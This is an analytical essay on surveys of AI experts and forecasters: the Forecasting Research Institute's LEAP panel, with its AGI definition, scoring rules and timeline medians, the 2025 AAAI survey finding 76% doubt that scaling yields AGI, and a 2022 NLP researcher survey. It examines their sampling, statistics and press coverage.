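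The experts who joined the panel aren't representative of those invited. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 14% of invitees had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, compared with 28% of those who answered the first survey. The institute counts anyone who works on AI safety as having such ties. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but only 8% of respondents. To correct for this, the institute gives each lab employee about twice the normal weight and each person with ties to effective altruism about half. The weighting barely changed the results, but it corrects the imbalance only if the lab employees who joined think like those who didn't. That may not be true, since people busy training the next model may be both less likely to join and more likely to expect AGI soon.

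Sixty superforecasters answer the same questions as the experts. Most earned the title by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in a year of a geopolitical forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Including both groups lets the Forecasting Research Institute test whether knowledge of AI or forecasting skill matters more. In an earlier tournament, the institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate and that both underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that superforecasters had recently underestimated it more than AI experts had.

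### How the institute asks and scores

Each survey has five or six questions. Experts get about $167 for completing one, and the median expert spends 44 minutes on it. Superforecasters get half as much and spend 90 minutes.

Every question comes with background information and a rule for deciding the answer. For a quantity, such as the share of taxi trips in driverless cars, members usually give three values, which they think the result has a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The institute then awards prizes for accuracy, which AI Impacts and GovAI didn't do.

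For yes-or-no questions it uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose someone privately believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they report 70%, their expected score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If they exaggerate and report 90%, or play safe and report 50%, their expected score rises to 0.25, which is worse. Reporting their true belief gives the best expected score, whatever that belief is.

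The rule for the three values works similarly. For a forecast x at probability q and a result y, the penalty is q(y − x) if the result is higher than the forecast and (1 − q)(x − y) if it is lower. A 25% value that is ten points too high receives a penalty of 7.5, while one that is ten points too low receives 2.5. This gives forecasters an incentive to choose a 25% value low enough that the result will probably exceed it. Large prizes for the very best forecasters can weaken this incentive by making it worth gambling on an extreme answer.

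Even a carefully worded question can be misunderstood. The institute threw out a question on AI tutoring in schools because forecasters had read it in opposite ways.

### AGI in 2050, if it comes this century

The institute asked about AGI in its eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of that job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour, and it is measured against professionals' performance in 2025.

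This definition is easier to meet than the older definitions of HLMI in some ways and harder in others. It doesn't require AI to do physical work such as plumbing. A system that charges $200 for work a person would do for $50 could count, though it would fail AI Impacts' test of being cheaper than human workers. But a system that drafts contracts slightly better than the median lawyer would pass GovAI's test for that task and fail this one, which requires it to beat nine lawyers out of ten. Falling short in a single office job is also enough to delay AGI. If AI could do only 80% of a diplomat's desk work, AGI wouldn't have arrived, however good AI was at everything else.

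A footnote in the institute's report shortens the definition to beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which is a stricter test than the 90th percentile.

Panel members first estimated the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert said 80%. Members then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports an expert median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave a median probability of 80%, and their median year was 2047.

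Asking in two steps solves a problem with GovAI's method, which fits a gamma curve that eventually rises to 100%. Dora, the hypothetical respondent who gave HLMI only a 30% chance of ever existing, could answer both parts honestly without having her estimate raised to 100%.

But it also makes the 2050 date easy to misread. If a person gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, they give it only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050. Applying the same multiplication to the experts' medians gives:

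| | By 2039 | By 2050 | By 2065 | Before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of AGI, assuming it arrives this century | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
| Chance of AGI without that assumption | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |

On these figures, AGI doesn't become more likely than not until the late 2050s, so saying that experts expect AGI by 2050 overstates their answers. The late-2050s date is approximate because the median chance and the median years may come from different people.

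The 26-year range from 2039 to 2065 reflects a typical expert's own uncertainty and excludes disagreement between experts. In the first three waves, disagreement between experts accounted for 51% of the total variation in forecasts and individual uncertainty for 49%. If the same split held for AGI, the combined range would be about 1.4 times as wide (the square root of 2), or 37 years.

The members were also predicting a vote, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most colleagues will take another five years to acknowledge it should answer 2045. The experts in the first wave were 37 on average, so they would be in their early sixties in 2050, and few of them will be alive to vote in 2099. The prizes can do little to improve these answers, since hardly anyone expects the question to be settled while the project is still paying prizes.

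LEAP members also had to name a year. In the AI Impacts and GovAI surveys, asking for a year led to earlier dates than asking for probabilities. Nobody has tested whether that happens with LEAP's question.

In the same survey, the median date for AI to manage eight-hour software tasks was 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters. The experts therefore expected this about twenty years before AGI. The gap makes sense if they think that programming is unusually easy to automate, or that the last few office jobs will be very hard to automate. It may also be another case of people giving much earlier dates for specific tasks than for anything called human-level.

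### Rapid progress and what could prevent it

In the first wave, members chose among three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. In the moderate one, it can handle nearly all jobs of up to five days. In the rapid one, no human freelancer can outperform it, and robots can enter any home in the world, wash the dishes and fix the plumbing. The institute's definition of AGI does not require robots, so AGI could arrive in what many members would call the moderate scenario.

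On average, the experts expected 23% of the panel to pick rapid in 2030 and 28% to pick slow, which leaves about half for moderate.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects that even the slow scenario is "either nearly AGI or AGI outright". That goes too far, because scientific breakthroughs in this scenario still come almost entirely from humans, and AI matches a competent assistant only on well-defined tasks of up to an hour. But the criticism is partly right, because the survey offered no option for less progress than "slow", so anyone who expected AI to stall in 2025 had to choose a scenario in which it had improved.

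In 2026 the institute asked when the rapid scenario would arrive and what would enable or block AGI by 2040, although its summary of the wave includes no results for either question. The answers from 2025 give some idea of the obstacles members had in mind. The institute first asked what AI's main cognitive limitations were, with no list to choose from, and in the next wave turned the replies into seven options:

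- making things up
- shallow reasoning outside mathematics and coding
- no long-term memory
- poor generalisation
- little ability to monitor itself or keep learning
- weak robotics
- trouble working with other AI systems

Most of these could delay AGI under the 2026 definition, but weak robotics couldn't. The institute's similar list of barriers to using AI included regulation, cost, unreliability, poor data and a lack of AI skills. Regulation could keep a system off the market, and a system that is too expensive or unreliable wouldn't qualify as AGI. But if companies are slow to train their staff, AGI could exist for years before they make much use of it.

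Members also disagreed about whether today's methods are good enough. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) summarizes the reasons people gave when asked in August and September 2025 whether AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem. Most of those who thought it likely believed that gradual improvements to language models would be enough. Those who thought it unlikely often argued that AI would need an entirely new architecture. These comments concern mathematics, not AGI, but they show that people's dates partly depend on their views about methods, which timeline questions don't measure.

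### Who has changed their mind

The institute published the spring results under the title *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, but the question it had repeated from the first wave wasn't about AGI. It was about how much AI will have changed society by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. These are the average answers of people who took part in both waves:

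| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

Superforecasters changed their forecasts about twice as much as experts did, halving the gap between the two groups. The share of experts who considered level 8 the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Among superforecasters, the most popular choice rose from level 7 to level 8.

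About 74% of individuals stayed within one point of their earlier forecast. Of the rest, 15% raised theirs by more than a point and 11% lowered theirs by more than a point. If these percentages refer to the 264 experts and superforecasters in the comparison, about 40 people made a large move up and 29 a large move down. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven more than one time in five. The averages rose in all three groups, and they are better evidence of a shift because they also include the small moves. But without knowing how much people's answers vary from one month to the next, it's hard to say how much of a 0.20-point rise is real.

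In the 2025 waves, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts overall, with a few exceptions. One exception was their forecast that AI-discovered drugs would make up 45% of sales of newly approved drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25%. By spring 2026, superforecasters gave earlier dates than experts for both AGI and eight-hour software tasks, but still expected a little less impact on society.

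The next two waves didn't produce a new AGI date. In the ninth (19 May to 10 June 2026), covered in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The tenth (16 June to 7 July) covered benefits. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with about 2% a year recently. Most experts therefore didn't expect explosive growth in 2050, even if AI beats the best human workers by 2030.

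The institute intends to repeat its recurring questions every year. If the AGI question is one of them, the first real measurement of whether panelists have changed their minds about AGI should come in spring 2027.

### What repetition adds and what it costs

The 264 people in the comparison are about two thirds of the 399 experts and superforecasters who answered at least one of the first three surveys. GovAI matched only 14% of the 2016 respondents, though after three years rather than nine months. With a panel of this size, researchers can detect changes that GovAI could easily have missed.

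The panel is surveyed monthly, but most waves cover new subjects, and members may go a year before they see the same question again. Sarma and colleagues argue that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s. AI capabilities can change even while a survey is open. When the spring survey opened, the longest software tasks that AI could do with 80% success took a person 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, the evaluation organisation METR reported just over three hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, so the last people to answer may have known about a result that the first hadn't seen.

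Members also drop out. The institute reports that the number of experts completing the survey fell by 23% after the first wave and by 4% after the second. The first loss may have been smaller, since the second wave still had 277 of the 339. Comparing only those who stayed avoids mistaking these losses for a change of opinion, but doesn't show what the others now think.

Panel members also influence each other. They don't debate or work in teams, but they all see the same background figures, and the institute publishes the results, so they can compare their forecasts with everyone else's. This may partly explain why superforecasters moved towards the experts. It can't be the only reason, because if the groups had just been copying each other, the experts' forecasts should have fallen, and they rose. Still, panel members who read the group's results will tend to agree more over time, whether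 or not their forecasts become more accurate.

Readers also depend on how the institute summarizes each wave. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, Good Judgment complains that a February 2026 post left out important nuance from the full report about when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment has an interest in superforecasters' reputation because it maintains the list of them, but the title of the spring post suggests that the full reports are worth checking.

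Scoring will eventually show which members are good at forecasting AI over a few years. The institute hopes this will help people decide whose long-range forecasts to trust, but it found no correlation between short-term accuracy and long-term beliefs in its earlier tournament. Accurate forecasters disagreed about the distant future much as everyone else did. If the same is true of LEAP, knowing who was right about 2027 won't help anyone choose between an AGI date of 2035 and one of 2065.

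## The 2025 AAAI survey on whether scaling reaches AGI

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published its survey on methods for reaching AGI in March 2025. Asked whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered thought this was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Probably far fewer people answered this question than the 475 researchers news stories usually cite, because AAAI let people choose which topics they answered questions about.

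### The society, its panel and its survey

AAAI covers all of AI, so it attracts people who work on logic, planning and robots as well as people who train neural networks. In 2008 it commissioned a panel to study the long-term influence of AI research on society. In the summer of 2024 its president, Francesca Rossi of IBM, recruited 24 experienced researchers for a much broader study. They held monthly calls, met for a day in January 2025, and wrote chapters on 17 topics, including AGI. Rossi announced the result at AAAI's annual conference, according to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025). The page for a later webinar series, AAAI's *The Future of AI Research*, gives the number of researchers as 25, apparently including Rossi.

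Most of the panel worked at universities, and a few worked at IBM, Microsoft, Sony or the research institute SRI. None of them came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, three of the companies most committed to scaling. Three people from outside the panel contributed to the AGI chapter: Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute in Montreal, Peter Norvig of Google and Besmira Nushi of Microsoft Research.

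The panel also wanted the opinion of the wider AAAI community, so AAAI's staff prepared and sent out a long survey, which 475 people answered (AAAI, 2025). Of these, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% gave corporate research, or about 90 people from companies of every kind. Just over half (53%) were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. About a fifth of respondents were students.

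AAAI's description of the survey doesn't give the number of people invited, so we can't calculate a response rate to compare with GovAI's 20%. It also doesn't compare the people who replied with those who didn't. The exact timing is unclear, but people must have answered between summer 2024, when the panel started work, and March 2025, when the report came out. OpenAI and DeepSeek released their first reasoning models, which use extra computing time on hard questions, during those months, and some respondents may have answered before they had tried one.

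### The answers about AGI

AAAI asked about four things under the heading of AGI:

| Subject | Majority answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | "Scaling up current AI approaches" is "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI | 76% |
| Priorities | Designing AI with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits comes before pursuing AGI directly | 77% |
| Ownership | If private companies develop AGI, it should be publicly owned | 82% |
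| A halt | Opposed to halting AGI research until there is a way to fully control the systems | 70% |

The 76% combines two answers, so it doesn't distinguish people with mild doubts from people who thought the idea hopeless. "Unlikely" can also mean anything from almost no chance to just under 50%.

People who discuss the result don't agree on what AGI means either. ELLIS Alicante's *AI researchers doubt current models will lead to achieving human intelligence* (2025) quotes the research foundation's scientific director, Nuria Oliver, whose definition includes "concepts as difficult as self-awareness". *Challenges on the Path to AGI* (frankhjung, 2026), a blog post based on the report, uses the term for AI that performs as well as a human across a wide variety of tasks. A respondent who shared Oliver's definition could expect scaling to automate every job in the economy and still answer "very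 unlikely", because a machine could do all that work without being self-aware.

On priorities, the other 23% chose the direct pursuit of AGI, according to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Van der Weij sees a lack of consensus on AGI as the main goal, though a split of 77 to 23 looks more like a consensus against making it the main goal. But the question forces a choice between two things that many people want together. Someone who hopes to build AGI carefully has no natural answer and may well pick the option that sounds more responsible, so the 77% isn't a count of researchers who don't want AGI.

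The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports the survey's ownership answer as support for AGI being "publicly controlled". Public ownership is a stronger demand than public control, because a government can control an electricity company by setting its prices and inspecting its plants while private investors keep all the shares.

If the same people answered all the questions, at least 52% must have both wanted public ownership and opposed a halt, since 82% and 70% add up to 152%. By the same reasoning, at least 46% both doubted scaling and opposed a halt. Those two opinions fit together, because a researcher who thinks current methods will fall short of AGI has less reason to want to stop them. Some of the 70% might still support a two-year pause, because full control is a very demanding condition and a halt that depends on it could last forever.

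### How many people answered

For several topics, AAAI reports what share of the 475 chose to answer. For two others, the number can be worked out from the percentages:

| Topic | Share of the 475 | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 55% | 262 |
| Public perception of AI | 36% | 171 |
| AI agents | 35% (inferred) | 167 |
| Ethics and safety | 34% (inferred) | 160 |
| Embodied AI, meaning AI with a physical body | 31% | 147 |

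Readers can infer how many people answered the ethics questions because AAAI gives most of the results to two decimal places. For example, 49.38% of respondents named responsibility as a pressing ethical challenge. No count out of all 475 people gives that figure, since 234 would be 49.26% and 235 would be 49.47%. But 79 out of 160 is 49.375%, which rounds to 49.38%. Ten of the chapter's twelve percentages fit a base of 160 respondents, and the other two fit 159, which would happen if one person skipped those questions. A base of 320 would also fit the ten, but only if all ten counts were even. In the chapter on agents, eight of the nine percentages fit a base of 167 and the other fits 163.

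The AGI answers are quoted as whole percentages without a respondent count, so the number of respondents can't be worked out the same way. Judging by the other topics, it was probably between 150 and 260. AGI interests researchers in most branches of the field, so the number may be towards the upper end.

If the number was 160, about 122 people doubted scaling. The usual formula for the margin of error on a share p among n people is

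1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.76 and n = 160, the margin of error is 6.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from 69% to 83%. The margin would be 5 points with 262 respondents and 4 points with all 475. In all three cases, a clear majority doubts that scaling will reach AGI.

### Why it matters who chose the questions

The formula applies only when chance alone decides who answers, but people selected themselves twice, by replying to the survey and then by picking AGI from its list of topics. If 122 of the 475 said they doubted scaling and 315 never saw the question, the share of doubters in the whole group could in principle be anywhere from 26% to 92%.

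Those extremes aren't realistic, but the effect of milder selection can be calculated. Among the people who answered, doubters outnumbered everyone else by 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. If doubters were twice as likely as others to choose the AGI questions, the ratio in the full group of 475 would be 1.6 to 1, and 61% would doubt scaling. For the full group to be evenly split, doubters would have to be 3.2 times as likely to answer. If they were half as likely to answer, the share of doubters in the full group would be 86%.

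A factor of 3.2 would be large for one step, but the effects of selection at the two steps multiply. If doubters were 1.8 times as likely as others to reply to the survey, and then 1.8 times as likely to choose the AGI topic, an even split among everyone AAAI invited would become the published 76%. The result is therefore good evidence that scepticism about scaling was common in the society, but weaker evidence that three quarters of its members shared it.

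It's hard to say whether self-selection made the sample more or less sceptical about AGI. Researchers tired of hype may have welcomed a chance to say so. But people who think AGI is close have an even stronger reason to be interested in the subject, and many sceptics may have skipped the questions because they consider AGI a distraction.

Researchers sometimes decline surveys because of their views on AI. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who later sat on Rossi's panel, was among about 20,000 researchers invited to an AI Impacts survey. He declined after reading the questions, objecting that many came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. If many people who share his views also declined, AI Impacts' results would overstate concern about AI. A survey from a society whose leaders doubt the hype could deter a different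 group of researchers.

Interest in a subject also affected who answered. Of the people who took the questions on embodied AI, 74% called it at least somewhat relevant to their own research. These were the 31% of respondents who had chosen the topic, so the share among AI researchers in general is probably much lower. The chapter on embodied AI warns readers about this bias, as does *AI Perception vs. Reality*, the chapter on public perception chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks.

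### Half symbolic

AAAI also asked what minimum share of "symbolic" techniques AI would need to reach human-level reasoning. Symbolic AI programs can derive new statements from explicit rules and logical relations, such as "a daughter is a child" and "people love their children". Training a neural network instead adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights until the network gives good answers to its training examples.

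Of the people who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8% put the minimum at 50% or more. That is about 162 people, or a third of the 475.

This majority depends on the people who chose exactly 50%. Of all respondents, 24.8% said 75% or more and 38.2% said 25% or less. Nobody's answer lay between 25% and 50%, presumably because people had to choose from a short list of round numbers, so the remaining 37% must have picked 50%. Some of them probably meant it, and others may have chosen it because they were unsure. Among everyone else, those who wanted little or no symbolic AI outnumbered those who wanted mostly symbolic AI by about three to two.

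It is also unclear what the percentage measures. Stockfish, the strongest chess program, judges positions with a neural network and searches a symbolic tree of legal moves. It could count as half symbolic because it has two parts, or as almost entirely symbolic or almost entirely neural, depending on whether you count lines of code, computing time or contribution to playing strength. Similarly, if a language model answers a maths question by writing and running a short Python program, one respondent might call that 5% symbolic because the neural network does the difficult part, and another might call it 50%.

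The respondents were not typical either. For 79% of them, reasoning was relevant to their own research, and researchers who have spent years on logical methods tend to think that AI needs them. Yet even this group defined reasoning fairly loosely. Only 37.4% thought that a process must guarantee correct results to count as reasoning, and only 23.7% thought it must use a formal system. The chapter describes this as a little disappointing and suggests that the field should do more to explain the value of formal methods.

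Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, reprinted from *Nature*, describes the dispute behind the question. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, argued in his 2019 essay "The bitter lesson" that researchers' attempts to build human knowledge into machines repeatedly lose to simpler methods that use more data and computing power. For example, chess programs that relied on human strategies lost to programs that learned from large numbers of games. Sutton still thinks adding a symbolic element is "probably a mistake". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disagrees, and other critics of the essay point to hybrids such as the chess program Stockfish.

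Researchers can doubt scaling and still disagree with Marcus. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that simply scaling up language models wouldn't lead to human-level AI, but he also called neurosymbolic methods, which combine neural networks with symbolic AI, "incompatible" with how neural networks learn. Many respondents to the AAAI survey may have had similar views, wanting new kinds of neural networks rather than larger versions of existing ones. Asked how to make AI more factual, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important, the highest share for any approach listed. The same approach also ranked highest for making AI trustworthy, at 77%.

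### The panel's reasons for doubt

In the AGI chapter, the panel points out that there is no agreed test for AGI, then describes what AI systems of early 2025 still lacked. The Decoder summarizes the main gaps:

- **Long-term planning.** The systems struggled to work out and follow a long series of steps towards a distant goal.
- **Continual learning.** A model stops learning when its training ends. If you correct its mistake on Monday, it will make the same mistake on Tuesday unless other software has saved the correction and shows it to the model again.
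- **Episodic memory.** People remember particular events and their order, such as which keys they have already tried in a lock. The models had no structured memory of this kind.
- **Causal reasoning.** A model can learn that umbrellas and wet streets go together without grasping that opening an umbrella doesn't make it rain.
- **Interaction with the real world.** Speech and image processing had improved enormously, but the systems still lacked a deeper understanding of physical reality.

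Elsewhere in the report, the panel connects the last two gaps by arguing that a robot can test ideas about cause and effect, while a system that only reads text or watches video just sees which events occur together. For example, a robot can push a cup, see whether it falls, and then push it differently. Text also leaves out much of what everybody already knows, because nobody bothers to write it down. But the panel concedes that a body isn't strictly necessary for learning about causes.

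Weaknesses in current systems count against scaling only if they would remain in larger ones, and some are more likely to remain than others. Continual learning is the sceptics' strongest example, because a model whose weights are fixed after training will still have this limit when it is a hundred times bigger. Learning continually would require changing the design or adding something to it. Long-term planning is a much weaker example, because larger models might make fewer errors. A model that makes an error in one step out of twenty will usually fail at a fifty-step plan, while one that makes an error in one step out of a thousand will usually succeed.

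Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, who sat on the panel, has a more fundamental objection. He told Live Science (*Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*) that current approaches all train large "feedforward circuits", which pass information through a fixed series of layers from input to output. Such circuits represent some concepts very inefficiently. In the board game Go, for instance, a group of connected stones can have any size and shape. A short program can check whether two stones are connected by moving from neighbour to neighbour for as long as necessary. A circuit with a fixed number of layers can't repeat a step indefinitely, so it has to learn a vast number of separate patterns, and some will be missing. Russell thinks this is why language models need so much data, and why ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs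 by steering the game towards patterns the programs haven't learned.

The objection is strongest for a single pass through the network. A language model that writes out its reasoning makes another pass for each new word, with its earlier words as input, so it can repeat a step without a fixed limit, much as the short program does. But it may not have learned the right step to repeat.

Russell also told Live Science that the gains from scaling since GPT-4 had been "incremental and expensive", and that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. He may be right about the companies' motives, but these don't affect whether scaling works. Live Science adds that DeepSeek undercut the case for scaling by matching expensive models at a fraction of their cost. But DeepSeek's savings could equally support scaling, because if training becomes ten times cheaper, the same budget buys ten times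 as much of it.

Parts of the report are optimistic. The panel members who wrote about embodied AI see "no intrinsic obstacles" to building a robot with human-level abilities, and say researchers may already have some or even most of the building blocks. The AGI chapter also makes a case for specialised systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. If a narrow system can already speed up science, society can have one of the main benefits people hope to get from AGI without building it. This may be partly why so many respondents didn't want the direct pursuit of AGI to be the top priority.

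Russell and two other panel members, Holger Hoos and Eric Horvitz, discussed the subject in a video moderated by Rossi. AIhub posted it on 12 December 2025 as the first in a series about the report (*AAAI 2025 presidential panel on the future of AI research*, 2025). The conversation probably took place six months earlier, since UMBC's *The Past, Present and Future of Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) announced a one-hour AAAI webinar on AGI with the same four people for 16 June. The video is therefore not good evidence of what they thought in December.

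The choice of speakers shows that someone can doubt current methods without dismissing AGI. Russell co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety. The chapter's most prominent long-term concern is that machines more capable than people would pursue the wrong objectives and nobody could stop them.

### How the press reported it

Most news reports got the 76% right but changed the question or the number of people. Live Science wrote that "out of the 475 AI researchers queried", 76% doubted that scaling up large language models would achieve AGI. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* attributed the view to "a panel of hundreds" of researchers, which merges the 24 people who wrote the report with those who answered the survey.

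The change from "current AI approaches" to "large language models" is inaccurate but mostly harmless. Scaling up language models alone can't be more likely to produce AGI than scaling up all current approaches, language models included. Anyone who answered "unlikely" to AAAI's question should give the same answer to the narrower one, and the share of doubters might even be higher. TechSpot's description of the question as being about adding computing power and data to current models is also inaccurate but mostly harmless. The Decoder named language models in its headline but more accurately wrote "existing AI systems" in the article. Fortune (2025) kept the phrase "scaling up current approaches", though it used the result to suggest that most academics in the field agreed with LeCun about language models.

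"Dead end", from the Live Science headline, is a more serious distortion. A researcher could say that scaling alone is unlikely to work and still expect language models to be the most important part of AGI, combined with a better memory and a way to keep learning.

IBM's *Beyond big models* says that most of the researchers surveyed believe deep learning alone isn't enough for AGI, which is also hard to justify from the 76%. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers, including networks that nobody has designed yet, so it covers far more than scaling up what exists. A respondent who was waiting for a new kind of neural network would doubt current approaches but still believe deep learning is enough. The answers about symbolic techniques support IBM's claim better, though they concern human-level reasoning and come from the people who chose that topic. IBM has an interest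 in the matter because it employs Rossi and backs neurosymbolic methods as a route to AGI.

Scientific American similarly reports that the vast majority of AAAI members surveyed said neural networks alone would not be enough to match human intelligence, and that most thought a "heavy dose" of symbolic AI would be necessary. The survey's question about the amount of symbolic AI, however, concerned reasoning, which is only one part of intelligence.

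Other figures from the survey are also based on only some of the respondents. Live Science reports that 79% of "the survey's respondents" said perceptions of AI's capabilities don't match reality. Only 36% of the 475 respondents answered the questions on perception, so the 79% is about 135 people, or 28% of all respondents.

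## Other surveys of researchers on scaling, goals and pace

Nearly three years before AAAI published its result, researchers who work on language rejected a similar claim about scaling by an even larger margin. They also greatly overestimated how many of their colleagues agreed with it.

### What language researchers thought of scaling

Large language models came out of natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. In May and June 2022, about half a year before ChatGPT launched, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) asked people in the field whether they agreed with 32 contested statements. Only 17% agreed that scaled-up versions of "established existing techniques" will be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that could exist this century.

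The survey was aimed at people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 took part, or about 5%. The results exclude another 153 people who completed the survey but hadn't published enough. The 5% isn't a normal response rate, because the team didn't work from a list. They advertised on Twitter and mailing lists, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin, wrote personally to several hundred prolific authors, and promised to give $10 to charity for each person who finished.

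The survey reached 37% of its respondents through Twitter. Americans made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional society. Having more Americans probably didn't lower the 17% figure and may have raised it. 61% of Americans thought that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31% of Europeans, and people who thought so tended to have more faith in scaling. But 73% of respondents were academics, and a sample with more people from the companies that train the largest models might have shown more support for scaling.

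The statement is about language, but AGI would have to handle language too, so anyone who thinks scaling will fall short on language should also doubt that it will produce AGI. The 83% disagreement therefore supports AAAI's finding that 76% consider this unlikely. Self-selection by topic is also less of a problem here than in AAAI's survey. Michael and colleagues showed every statement to everyone, and although people could skip a statement or call it ill-posed, fewer than 20% did so for any one statement.

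Some of the 83% may have had only mild doubts. The statement referred to "practically any important problem", so someone who expected scaling to solve nineteen out of twenty important problems would have had to disagree.

The two surveys found similar levels of doubt, but the methods that counted as "existing" in 2022 were also somewhat different from the "current AI approaches" of early 2025. Training a model to reason at length before it answers wasn't an established technique in 2022, but it was becoming one when AAAI ran its survey. A researcher who disagreed in 2022 because they thought a necessary technique was missing might have counted it as current by early 2025.

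Half of the language researchers thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems in NLP, and 51% said the same of strong built-in assumptions designed by experts, such as symbolic systems. AAAI found more support for such methods, even though it asked about a stronger claim. Of its respondents on reasoning, 62% said that symbolic techniques would make up half of what a machine needs for human-level reasoning. The most likely reason for the difference is that most of those respondents worked on reasoning themselves.

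### What they thought their colleagues believed

After each group of statements, Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict what share of the target population would agree with each one. They took the idea from a survey of philosophers. The organisers of that survey suspected that the "received wisdom" in a field is often just what most people in the field believe the majority thinks.

For the statement about scaling, the average prediction was 47%, thirty points too high. It was the largest error in the survey. Here are some of the others:

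| Statement | Agreed | Average prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| Better data and accuracy can solve AI's main ethical problems | 25% | 47% |
| Text-only tests can measure whether a model understands language | 36% | 47% |
| Most research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
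| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 82% | 53% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks | 88% | 65% |

The survey doesn't establish that the typical researcher thought half the field believed in scaling, because most of the predictions in the table are fairly close to 50%, whatever the true figure was. Respondents chose from five ranges (0–20%, 20–40% and so on), and the analysis treated each answer as the midpoint of its range. A person with no idea would naturally choose the middle range, which counts as 50%. If enough people do that, the average prediction will be too high for every unpopular opinion and too low for every popular one, even if nobody holds a mistaken belief.

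Ignorance can't fully explain these errors, though. The average prediction for the statement about linguistic structure was at most 38%, when the true figure was 50%. People expected the claim about scaling to be more popular than this one, but it was only a third as popular. If they had been guessing, they would have given both about the same number.

Another question produced a similar result. Respondents chose where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, then ranked the options by how popular they thought each would be. They expected "hardware and data scaling" to come top. Instead, 33% chose "problem formulation and task design", the most common answer, which only 12% had predicted would be the most popular.

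The predictions could have been right if the sample was unrepresentative, since people were predicting the views of all 6,323 authors and only one in twenty of those answered. For the true share to be 47%, believers in scaling would have to have been about 4.3 times less likely than others to take part. That isn't impossible with such a low response rate, but nothing in the survey suggests that the sample was so skewed.

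The simplest explanation is that believers in scaling got more attention, because people who build very large language models are more visible than people who quietly doubt them. Google had announced one such model, PaLM, only a month before the survey opened. Michael and colleagues likewise suggest that popular discussion of scaling may not reflect what the research community thinks.

These active researchers were describing their own colleagues, and they were badly off on the most discussed question of the day. That is a reason to be wary when an insider reports what "everyone in the field" believes. The few who called themselves completely confident in their predictions had the largest average error, 20.9 percentage points, compared with 18.5 for those who were only slightly confident. AAAI didn't ask its respondents to predict each other's answers, so nobody knows whether its 76% result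 would have surprised them.

### Doubting scaling but seeing progress

The same researchers were much more evenly divided about AGI. Fifty-seven percent agreed that recent work on large models, such as language models, was a significant step towards it, and 58% thought that understanding AGI and its risks and benefits should be a significant priority for the field. Michael and colleagues deliberately did not define AGI, reasoning that any definition would strike some respondents as wrong. They told respondents to use the term as they thought the community should.

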